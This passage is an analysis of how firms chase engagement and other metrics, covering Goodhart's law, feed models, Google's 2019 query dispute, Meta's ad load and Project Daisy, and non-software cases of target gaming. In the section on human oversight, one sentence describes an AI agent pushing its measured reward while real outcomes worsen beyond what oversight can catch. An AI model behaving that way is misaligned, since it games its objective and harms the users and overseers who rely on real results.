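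In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suspect that recommendation systems are especially prone to heavy tails, because their output changes the people whose reactions they measure. In their simulation, an algorithm repeatedly shows a user an item and asks in which direction she would like the next one to move. Her answers drift toward what she has already seen, as if she were becoming addicted to it. The designers compare 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this drift.

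Across all versions, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction, which would look respectable in most tests. But the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems. The example does support a recommendation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face.

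Independence is probably the weakest assumption in these calculations. A reviewer commenting beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that proxies tend to fail systematically outside the conditions in which people chose them. For instance, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example in which worse options tend to have larger errors, so maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal. A feed would be like this if its emptiest posts had the most enticing headlines.

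But *Clickbait vs. Quality* reports that higher-quality posts in a Twitter dataset tended to use more attention-grabbing tricks. The paper's model may explain this. In it, users won't put up with many tricks unless the content is good enough to make up for them.

### Impulses and considered preferences

Much of the error in feeds comes from users themselves. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. A host who refills a salad bowl is less likely to make this mistake.

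In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Her considered self decides whether to open the app and knows what is likely to happen if she does. But some items trigger an impulse to see the next one, and her considered self then gets no say. Four numbers determine the outcome:

- *v* is the average value of an item while she still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
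- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

Her expected utility from opening the app, and the expected number of items she sees, are

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants. The second term covers the items she sees after she has had enough, when she gains nothing and loses the time. If her utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

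Take *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to put down.

| Chance of impulse (*p*) | Items seen | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises from 10 items to 14 while the user loses most of the benefit, and then she quits. If the platform had instead left *p* at 0 and made the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to about 0.929, she would also have seen 14 items, but her utility would have been 7. A platform that observes only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

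Making content harder to put down can also make it more enjoyable, up to a point. Suppose *v* rises with the impulse, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.5*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.55 increases the session from 10 items to about 11 and utility from 5 to about 6.5. Raising *p* further to about 0.905, where engagement peaks, increases the session to more than 19 items and reduces utility to zero. A human team that ran out of time or ideas at 11 items would leave the user much better off than software that kept raising *p* to that peak. This is probably the best argument for counting limited effort as a form of human moderation.

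The platform in this model aims to make users happy and has no rival, so neither greed nor competition explains the harm. A rival might even reduce the harm. If a better alternative raised *W* to 1.2 in the first example, the longest session the user would accept would fall from 15 items to 12.5. Ichihashi and Kim's platforms face a similar limit.

A television scheduler can also make this mistake without software, by reading high ratings as proof that viewers are happy. Software adds precise control over an enormous supply of content, which makes it possible to tailor what each person sees to hold their attention. Experiments that replace editors with software, or change how a feed ranks posts, can test how much this control matters in practice.

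### People still set the objective

The main objection to the automation view is that software doesn't choose its own target. The ranking in X's feed still depends on how much weight each action gets, even though X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Likes and reposts raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. X also limits how many posts by the same author appear, and filters out spam, violence and gore.

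Some choices that people build into feeds have little to do with engagement. NYU's CSMaP, a research center on social media and politics, examined code that Twitter published in 2023 and found that a paying subscriber's posts could get four times the usual score among the subscriber's followers and double among everyone else. Software applied the multipliers, but someone presumably chose them for business reasons.

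Landlords who used the rent-setting software YieldStar also had discretion. They could change its settings or reject its suggestions, although former RealPage employees told ProPublica that clients adopted as many as 90% of them. At a building near Dallas, leasing slowed sharply after the software recommended steep increases. Staff asked for a review, and the landlord then raised rents more gradually.

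Defenders of the automation view can reply that someone has to foresee a limit on software and write it down, whereas a leasing agent can balk at a cruel rent increase without a rule about cruelty. Thomas and Uminsky quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at *The New York Times*, who argued that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or therefore which metrics will capture it. Presumably nobody can know in advance every limit the software will need, either.

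Checking the software's choices by hand is no substitute at this scale. If a feed made a billion choices a day and each took ten seconds to review, the company would need about 347,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that when the range of things an AI agent can optimize grows faster than human oversight, the agent can pursue the measured reward aggressively while actual outcomes get worse.

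This reply is convincing for harms that nobody anticipates or can see in the data, like those in the model of impulsive users. It is weaker for harms that managers have already noticed, because they can often change one rule and affect every later choice the software makes, which is easier than changing the habits of thousands of employees. Unwritten limits also fail. When England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times, some hospitals canceled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room.

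The automation view explains how a firm can push a metric much further than its staff would have, and why the firm may not notice the damage. It doesn't explain as well why managers who know about the damage and have a fix would decide against using it. Managers at Meta have faced that choice over Facebook's feed. Managers who reject a fix may fear losing users to a rival, or they may just want the revenue.

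## The case that advertising revenue and market power drove it

Some critics of the large platforms think the pressure starts with advertising revenue, rather than with competition or automation. Managers pursue time spent because it brings in that revenue, which owners and investors reward. Market power then determines how far managers can go, since users who have no better alternative will put up with more ads or a known problem. On this view, software is only the means, and firms pursue the metric hardest where their rivals are weakest.

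The writer Cory Doctorow is the best-known proponent of this view. In 2022 he coined the word "enshittification" for the decay of online platforms. In his account, a platform first treats users well to attract them. Once they can't leave without losing their friends or purchases, it makes the service worse for them to please advertisers and other business customers. When those customers depend on it too, it gives them worse terms and keeps the gains for its shareholders. Doctorow says competition used to help prevent this, as did employees who refused to make the product worse, which is a form of human restraint.

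The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, made a related argument in court. It alleged that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It also argued that Meta had let quality fall by adding ads and neglecting posts from friends. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

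### Ads as the price of a free app

People get to use a free app partly in exchange for looking at ads, so ad load works somewhat like a price. Suppose a user would spend 100 minutes a day on an app with no ads, and spends two minutes less for each percentage point of ad load. If revenue depends on ad load multiplied by minutes, the app earns the most at an ad load of 25%, when the user spends 50 minutes a day on it.

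Now a good rival appears, and each percentage point of ad load cuts her time by four minutes. An ad load of 25% would drive her away entirely, and the most profitable level falls to 12.5%. The owners want revenue as much as before and the software is the same, but competition has halved the ad load by giving her somewhere else to go.

Market power can have a similar effect on design. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a platform with no competitors, facing a user with plenty of attention, makes its service so addictive that she gains nothing from joining.

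### Google's 2019 dispute over query growth

The Justice Department's antitrust case against Google made public several email threads in which managers argued about how hard to pursue a metric. Google had about 90% of the search market, a share it attributes to having a better product. A judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly.

Google kept the search managers responsible for unpaid results apart from the managers who sold ads. In the thread headed by Gomes's *Getting ridiculous* (2019), Nick Fox, head of product for search, compared the arrangement to a factory where the ads team was responsible for the price of each widget and the search team for the number of widgets. He thought the ads team was complaining that the search team wasn't doing enough to raise the quantity.

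The thread began on 1 February 2019, after finance staff asked for a few million more daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a search engineering manager, refused to commit to this. He wrote that the ads team could adjust a model to reach its target for revenue per thousand searches, but he had no such control over the number of daily users. This supports the automation view, since software had made revenue per thousand searches much easier to steer than the number of daily users.

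A second demand was to increase commercial queries, meaning searches related to buying something, by 2% that year. Thakur objected that helping people finish a task faster would reduce the number of searches, at least at first. The number of searches can also rise when the product gets worse. Suppose one search in 20 contains a spelling mistake. If Google stopped correcting mistakes and everyone who made one retyped their search, queries would rise by 5%, more than twice the goal.

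On 4 February, the 2% figure was removed from the company's published internal goals because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. The next day, two ads managers declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, over search revenue. Their message, which appears in Fisher's *search revenue code yellow* (2019), listed weak query growth as the first of three causes. They also asked recipients not to spread the news, since Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

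Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote on 6 February that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue. He wanted more thought given to keeping users in the long run, and mentioned DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that advertises its privacy.

The code yellow ended after seven weeks. According to the trial transcript in The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023), Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering", which meant earning more from each thousand searches. He added that query growth was still weak and would need drastic steps. Gomes drafted an annoyed reply pointing out that his team could easily raise queries in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction. Google staff likewise noted in slides on the company's 2019 commercial goals that short-term query growth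 was easy to get at users' expense.

The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that Gomes never sent the draft and testified that his team would never have done such things. He and Raghavan agreed to replace the query count with a metric based on groups of queries, which presumably gives less credit for making people search twice. So the search managers won that argument. About a year later Gomes left the job, and Raghavan eventually ran both search and advertising.

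The pressure also reached the team behind Chrome, Google's browser. In *Important SQV Update* (2019), the ads manager Jerry Dischler asked for more queries from Chrome to rescue second-quarter results. One option was to undo a change to the browser's address bar launched seven months earlier. Anil Sabharwal, a Chrome manager, replied that everyone agreed this would be worse for users, and he offered other changes that would raise queries.

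Dischler asked him to reconsider, explaining that if Google missed its plan, the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter in a row, the company would disappoint Wall Street again, and the share price would fall. He also wrote that he didn't want to poison any team's culture. The emails end without a decision.

These emails are good evidence that investors' expectations pushed a dominant firm toward a number its managers distrusted. Gomes disputed part of this reading when he testified for Google in court. He said he wrote his email at six in the morning, out of frustration over one goal, and that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run.

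The emails are weaker evidence about market power. None of these managers argued that Google could safely annoy people because they had no alternative. Sabharwal argued instead that losing Chrome users would reduce searches far more than the change had. Gomes mentioned DuckDuckGo as a reason to worry less about growth, which suggests that even a small rival can encourage restraint.

But competition may also have set off the pressure on Google's managers. When Darin Fisher of the Chrome team forwarded the code yellow message, he guessed that Microsoft's Edge browser and Windows 10 were significant causes of the shortfall in searches. Nobody in these threads confirmed his guess, and Sabharwal later attributed part of the shortfall to forecasting.

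### Ad load at Facebook and Instagram

The evidence on ads in the FTC's case against Meta comes from measured behavior. In an experiment, Facebook withholds ads from a small group of users, who spend 7% more time on Facebook than other users do. Meta also estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often.

Such small effects give Facebook a strong incentive to show more ads. Suppose ads reduce a user's time on Facebook in proportion to their number, and each extra ad sells for the same price. Showing her 10% more ads would then reduce her time by about 0.7% and raise Facebook's revenue from her by about 9%. In practice, advertisers would probably pay less per ad as the supply grew, and some users might leave for good.

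The 7% figure doesn't explain why people put up with the ads. They may have no good alternative, as the FTC's theory implies, or they may not mind the ads much. Boasberg favored the second explanation. He noted that people can scroll past Meta's ads, that Meta tries to make them relevant, and that fewer than 0.01% of users had chosen the paid, ad-free versions it offers in Europe.

Meta also sets ad load separately for each user. It tracks how often each person clicks on ads and how much ads reduce their use of the app, and it shows more ads to those it predicts will cut back less. Suppose 10% more ads would reduce one person's time by 1% and another's by 15%. Revenue would rise by about 9% from the first person and fall by about 6% from the second, so Meta would gain by showing the extra ads only to the first. The most loyal users therefore tend to see the most ads. Staff could not make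 this calculation for hundreds of millions of people, so automation lets a firm use its market power more fully.

Boasberg accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion that Meta was a monopolist. The FTC had argued that because users dislike ads, a rising ad load amounted to a price increase. He gave two main replies:

- Ads are only one part of an app's quality, and Meta had added many features over the same years.
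- The ads themselves had improved. Meta's policy was to increase ad load only when ad quality was rising, and a growing share of people bought something or subscribed after seeing an ad.

He reasoned that Meta had probably always shown as many ads as users would tolerate. If better ads raised that limit, Meta could show more of them without making the app worse overall.

This is a good answer to the claim that a *rise* in ad load proves monopoly, but it doesn't show that the original level was competitive. A monopolist would also show as many ads as was profitable and add more when the ads improved. Boasberg allowed that the apps might still be worse than they would be with more competition, but he thought the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly before it could rely on that possibility.

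He compared setting ad load user by user to student discounts at movie theaters. Charging people different prices shows that a firm has some power over price, but almost every business has some, and US law requires much more than that for a monopoly.

The FTC's other evidence of declining quality was also open to doubt. Users' ratings of Meta in surveys had fallen, but they moved with news coverage and rose when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give much of his wealth to charity. Users told Meta they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook increased or reduced those posts by 20% in an experiment, time spent hardly changed. Boasberg took this as a sign that people didn't really want them. That inference is risky if time spent partly reflects impulse, as in the previous section's model.

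Meta's profits are harder to reconcile with the market-power view. Its projected rate of return rose as its apps turned into video feeds that compete with TikTok and YouTube. If its profits came from a monopoly over sharing with friends, they should have shrunk during that shift.

Much of this view is still consistent with the ruling. The FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, and Boasberg accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. The view also doesn't require a legal monopoly, only that users leave slowly enough for a company to profit from a worse product.

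### Project Daisy

Meta's test of a smaller change shows what restraint could cost the company. Project Daisy hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. Meta hoped to reduce teenagers' anxiety about likes and improve its reputation. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from a Harvard project, reconstructs what happened from documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked.

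Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks, from 14 November to 25 December 2019. The table shows the effects on its advertising business.

| Instagram metric | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 points |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% | ±0.30 points |
| Share of feed ads clicked | −0.61% | ±0.32 points |

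People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer of them. The number of daily users, their sessions and their time on the app also fell, though not among teenagers. Likes and comments fell among teenagers too. Revenue could have fallen by anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%, but even 1% is $100 million on every $10 billion of sales.

The benefits were modest. Users cared less about likes and compared their counts with other people's less often. In a separate survey analysis, Meta's researchers found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2%. Some people disliked the change because they used like counts to find posts worth reading.

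Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, and called the decision a judgment call. A later internal document gave two options, launching it with adjustments or blocking it for failing commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months after the recommended date, as a setting that was off by default. Meta's public explanation was that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying.

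Making the setting optional was a reasonable response to mixed feedback, but the feedback doesn't explain why the setting was off by default. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* blames commercial interests. That is plausible given the option to block the launch, although the leaked documents it describes don't establish who made the final decision or why. Even if revenue was the reason, Daisy is poor evidence for market power, because TikTok was already drawing users' time away from Instagram in 2019. Managers who feared a rival would have disliked the fall in engagement as much as managers who had none.

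The researchers recommended dropping the project on Facebook. Tests in Australia found no clear effect on revenue, but ad clicks and sessions fell. Teenagers on Facebook also reported benefits, but they were only about 5% of its users, and older users had not worried much about likes.

### Future rivals and impatient investors

Defenders of the competition view can reply that a dominant firm may still fear competitors. The FTC's case partly depends on this, since it alleged that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp because they threatened its position. A firm that expects a challenger may push engagement now so that users have stronger habits when the challenger arrives. Its behavior would then look like a comfortable monopolist's, although its motive would be competitive.

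They can also argue that Google's managers have to compete for capital even if no one can take their users, because shareholders can sell Google's stock and buy another company's. Dischler's worry about the share price fits this argument. He pointed out that a fall would hurt the morale of employees in expensive cities.

This reply seems to stretch the word "competition" too far. Nearly every listed company competes for capital, so competition for capital can't explain why some push a metric harder than others. It also has a different remedy, since a strong new search engine would give Google's users an alternative without making its shareholders more patient.

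### When a strong rival arrives

In their simplest forms, the competition view implies that a dominant firm should pursue metrics harder when it suddenly faces a strong competitor, while the market-power view implies that it should ease off because users can now leave.

Competition and market power could each lead a firm to pursue a different metric harder. A firm with a rival may make its feed more compulsive to win more of users' time, but it may also show fewer ads because users are quicker to leave when they see too many. In Calvano and colleagues' model of Instagram, an addictive rival led the app to give up ad revenue for more frequent use.

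There is some sign that Meta shows fewer ads where it faces more competition. It shows fewer ads on Reels, its short videos, and the shift toward them reduced its revenue in the short term. The FTC attributed the smaller number of ads to competition from TikTok, and said posts from friends have no comparable rival. But new products may carry fewer ads at first for other reasons. Google's slides, for example, mention a delay between launching a search feature and making money from ads on it.

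The events at Google in 2019 also suggest that competition doesn't always reduce ad load. When searches came in below forecast, the ads team made up the difference by earning more from each one. If Fisher was right about Edge, a competitor's gains led Google to push revenue per search harder, at least for a quarter. A firm that has promised investors a certain amount of revenue may respond to losing users by trying to earn more from those who remain, even if that makes it easier for the rival to win them too.

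## How hard people in competing firms chase metrics without automation

If competition alone can make firms pursue metrics harder, it should have done so before automation. A well-known example is the newspaper war in New York in the 1890s. In 1895 William Randolph Hearst bought the *Journal* and sold it for one cent, half the price of Joseph Pulitzer's *World*, according to the website Brewminate. *Yellow Journalism and the Circulation War of 1896* recounts that when Pulitzer added a color supplement with a popular comic strip, Hearst started his own and hired the cartoonist away. Both papers embellished stories to raise circulation, and the blog History of Journalism says they made some up.

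By September 1899 the two owners were considering a truce. Columbia University Libraries' *Joseph Pulitzer and The World* describes a draft agreement to fix prices and stop each paper from hiring away the other's staff with higher pay. Rivals who both lose by escalating, like those in the two-platform game, would want such a deal. But these terms would have protected the owners' profits without making either paper more truthful.

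Rivalry with Hearst can't fully explain how hard New York newspapers chased circulation. Pulitzer had already brought sensational news to the *World*, and History of Journalism describes its circulation growing from 15,000 to 600,000 before Hearst became a threat. Newspapers also wanted advertising from department stores, which preferred papers with many readers. And nobody can know what would have happened if Hearst had stayed in San Francisco.

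### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, from AAA downward. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones, which lower their borrowing costs. Investors use the ratings for free and want them to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but the share of ratings issued by Fitch, a smaller agency, grew from less than a tenth in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

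*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. It measures competition by Fitch's share of bond ratings in each industry and year from 1995 to 2006. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, the two established agencies rated firms 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to upgrading about one firm in five by one step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduced the estimate to about one firm in nine.

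The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the test, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An honest rating may annoy a paying customer, but it protects the agency's reputation and therefore its future profits. If a rival will take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to be strict. Here market power seems to have encouraged restraint, the opposite of what critics of dominant platforms would expect.

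This evidence is limited because Fitch's growth was not random, so something else about an industry could have raised both Fitch's share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and either growth in an industry's debt or several measures of its profitability. The question is still contested. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it with their own controls in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, comparing the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations.

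The result may also depend on who pays and how soon mistakes come to light. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition had good effects on stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their predictions are soon proved right or wrong, whereas a bond may take 20 years to mature. Which rival gains ground may matter too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did.

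### Emissions tests and nearby garages

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of the test. Garages therefore can't compete for drivers by charging less, but they can attract them by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

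A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 measured competition by the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional garage raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighborhood. On average, about 70 of every 1,000 cars failed, so one more nearby garage lowered that number to about 69.

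That is a small effect, but it was larger where cheating was easier or more profitable:

| Group | Extra passes per 1,000 cars for each nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | 2.5 |
| Newer cars | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | 1.1 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Established garages | 0.7 |
| Garages in their first year | 2.9 |

Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and this was more likely to work on the older cars because the rules for them were looser. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so garages had less to gain by pleasing them. New garages needed customers most, but those with no rivals nearby were stricter than established garages. New garages became more lenient than established ones only once they had about five rivals.

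Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The car's own computer detects the faults in these tests, so the case also shows that people can get around automated measurement.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. As a check, they looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 8 cars per 1,000 for each additional garage nearby. A lack of competition could explain why the rates didn't rise, but not why they fell, so areas with many garages may differ in ways that the controls missed.

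### Shleifer on whether competition restores restraint

The garages fit Shleifer's argument that competition, rather than greed, can explain the spread of conduct that people condemn. In one of his examples, a customs official takes a bribe and lets an importer pay a lower tariff. The importer can then undercut honest rivals, who must bribe officials too or lose business. The official and the importer have no reason to report the bribe, just as the mechanic and the driver have no reason to report a false pass.

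Manipulation of corporate earnings is the closest of his examples to metric pursuit. Investors use reported earnings as a proxy for a company's prospects. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, many young firms paid for their operations by issuing shares, and higher reported earnings let them raise money more cheaply. Some might not have survived without creative accounting. Established firms also had a reason to manipulate earnings, because a low share price could make them takeover targets for companies with high share prices.

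Shleifer doubts that markets will correct such behavior by themselves. Investors may eventually punish firms that manipulate their earnings, but honest firms may not stay independent long enough to benefit. He expects moral pressure to work better on firms with profits to spare. Protesters might persuade Nike to stop its suppliers from hiring children, since its brand earns enough to cover the cost, but a manufacturer that barely breaks even can't afford to comply. Regulation also works poorly where the state has little power to enforce it.

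He still thinks competition probably improves conduct in the long run, for two reasons. Competition makes people richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. The growth it brings also changes what people consider ethical, replacing tribal loyalties with broader ideas of cooperation. Both effects depend on the wealth of a whole society and could take generations. Competition could still make one industry worse for decades, so these effects may do little for people who use feeds today.

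Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) are less worried about competition in *The Morality of Markets*. In their model, intense competition doesn't change the behavior of profitable suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, but it may lower the standards of nonprofits and unusually ethical suppliers. If they are right, competition does harm mainly among the suppliers who would otherwise show the most restraint.

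### Newsrooms that count clicks

Online newsrooms help separate measurement from automation because people still choose the stories, even though software counts the clicks. The sociologist Angèle Christin spent more than 400 hours in six newsrooms in the United States and France and conducted about a hundred interviews. In *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*, Christin (2014) reports that editors checked live traffic figures to decide where to place articles on the homepage and how to make headlines more appealing. Many writers claimed not to care about page views, but they almost always checked whether they had made the top ten.

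Without automation, the number therefore guided more decisions and editors reacted to it faster, both signs of harder metric pursuit. But the same software had different effects at the two publications Christin compared, one American and one in France, where the state heavily subsidizes the news media. The French writers cared much more about clicks, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018), because they saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate. They should have cared less if commercial pressure were the main cause. The American writers treated traffic as a technical game, separate from their professional identity.

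Commercial pressure still had some effect at the American publication. Its writers were fairly unconcerned, but its editors felt responsible for commercial success and made significant decisions based on the figures. With only one publication from each country, it is hard to separate the effects of competition from those of national traditions in journalism.

Two American companies used Chartbeat, a popular program for tracking traffic, in very different ways. For *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) interviewed staff at *The New York Times* and at Gawker Media, a network of blogs. Gawker displayed its top stories on a large screen, publicly ranked its writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on visitor numbers. Writers couldn't predict which posts would succeed, so they posted as often as possible. One writer compared this to buying lottery tickets and admitted that it left less time for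 longer reported stories.

Gawker's writers also showed that people can satisfy a metric without serving its purpose. Managers wanted them to talk with readers, and told them to join the comments on at least 80% of their posts. Writers told Petre they could easily reach the target with replies like "great point!"

At the *Times*, most reporters couldn't see the traffic figures at all, and the figures had little influence on editors' decisions. Both companies needed online readers and advertising, so the mere presence of competition can't explain the difference. The *Times* had a controlling family and a strong professional culture to shield its newsroom, although its finances were strained.

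Much of the rivalry at Gawker was internal. A writer at Jezebel, its feminist site, badly wanted to beat the traffic of Deadspin, its sports site, but cared little about how other companies' women's sites were doing. Staff could see their colleagues' numbers but mostly couldn't see those of outside competitors. Managers had created some of the pressure of a market within the firm by publishing rankings.

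Petre relied largely on what staff told her and didn't measure whether Gawker's articles changed. Gawker attracted competitive people, so its rankings may have caused less of their behavior than it appears.

### Targets without market rivals

People can also pursue a number hard when no rival firm threatens them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how managers of Soviet state enterprises, who had output targets to meet, neglected things the targets left out, such as quality. Their supervisors also wanted good figures, so they tolerated or even encouraged this manipulation.

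Soviet managers avoided exceeding their targets by much. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a large excess would lead to a harder target. According to one account from 1958, a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

England's health service later tried a milder version of this system. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance organization, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs. The government deliberately chose a system that didn't depend on hospitals competing for money. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't publish such ratings or tie performance to direct sanctions, so Bevan and Hood treat the difference as a natural experiment.

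By March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10% of waiting patients had waited that long, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Ambulance response times make it easier to separate the effect of sanctions from that of measurement, because the target stayed the same while the penalty for missing it grew. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some still managed only about 40%. After the target became an important part of the star ratings, even the worst reported nearly 70% in 2002–03.

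Some of the reported improvement was not real. Investigators found that a third of ambulance organizations had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Because nobody systematically audited the data, Bevan and Hood couldn't determine how much of the improvement was real.

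The pressure also harmed patients. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Other hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours.

People can therefore chase metrics very hard without automation or competition between firms. In the invented grid of pursuit scores, the organization with neither cause had the lowest score, but threats from above could make such an organization score much higher. Anyone comparing competing firms with sheltered ones should also check how each treats managers who miss their targets.

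### Limits on human pursuit

None of these cases shows that people would have pushed a metric as far as software does, because none includes a similar organization in which software made the same choices. Some suggest that people would have struggled to keep up. Gawker's editors could order a follow-up to a surprise hit for the next morning, but someone still had to write it. The garages treated customers differently, but the visible distinction was between luxury and ordinary cars, which is much coarser than the personalization of a feed.

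The form of the target also matters. Ambulance organizations tended to aim for 75% and not much more, and Soviet directors stopped a little above the plan. Some of their apparent restraint may have come from having a threshold to reach, and people told to raise a number without limit might have gone further. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement has no threshold at which to stop. Testing what software adds requires keeping the goal and the competitors the same before and after the software is introduced, which is roughly what happened when researchers replaced a news editor with an algorithm.

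## What automation changes when competition stays the same

Between December 2017 and April 2018, a large German news site tested an algorithm against its editors. Readers saw the editor's choice for the fourth article on some homepage visits and the algorithm's choice on others. The site had the same rivals, advertisers and journalists either way, so any difference in clicks came from the method of choosing that article.

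*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes a site that has more than 20 million visitors a month, has no paywall and depends heavily on advertising. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), the trial's registration, gives its size as more than 100 million user sessions. Each session was randomized separately, so the same person could see both versions at different times.

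The editor's version was the same for everyone. In the other version, the algorithm promoted one of the roughly 80 articles the editor had put on the homepage, without changing the top three. It picked from the category the reader seemed most likely to click, based on her past clicks and on what other readers were clicking. Half of its picks had been at least ten places lower on the page.

### When the editor won

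The fourth slot got 1.1% fewer clicks on average when the algorithm filled it. But when Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's sessions with the same reader's other sessions, the slot got about 4% more clicks with the algorithm. This comparison gives no weight to people who came only once, and the algorithm had no click history for them.

The editor got more clicks than the algorithm from readers who had made up to three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from about five visits, and by 50 visits it was getting 18.5% more clicks than the editor. After that, more data added little.

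The editor also had the advantage in some other conditions:

- **Unusual tastes.** With little personal data, the algorithm did about as well as the editor for readers with typical interests, but worse for the rest.
- **Surprising news.** The algorithm's slot drew fewer clicks on politics during surprising turns in Germany's coalition talks, and fewer on sports when German athletes won Olympic medals. An editor can recognize a big story before there are many clicks to count.
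- **Stale data.** For six days in January 2018, a coding error stopped the algorithm from using readers' latest clicks. It got 11% fewer clicks than the editor during that time.

These differences mean that a site can do better by using both the editor and the algorithm. Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate in the published version of the study, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, that the best combination could raise clicks by up to 13%. Suppose, for example, that half of all sessions come from new readers and half from regular readers, and that the algorithm gets 10% fewer clicks than the editor from new readers but 18% more from regular ones. Using the algorithm for everyone would gain 4%, while using it only for regular readers and keeping the editor for new ones would gain 9%.

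### What the 4% measures

The experiment provides limited evidence about human moderation because the editors were pursuing clicks too. They watched traffic figures closely, and the categories they favored on the homepage were the ones readers clicked. Claussen and colleagues therefore think the editors' aims may have differed little from the algorithm's.

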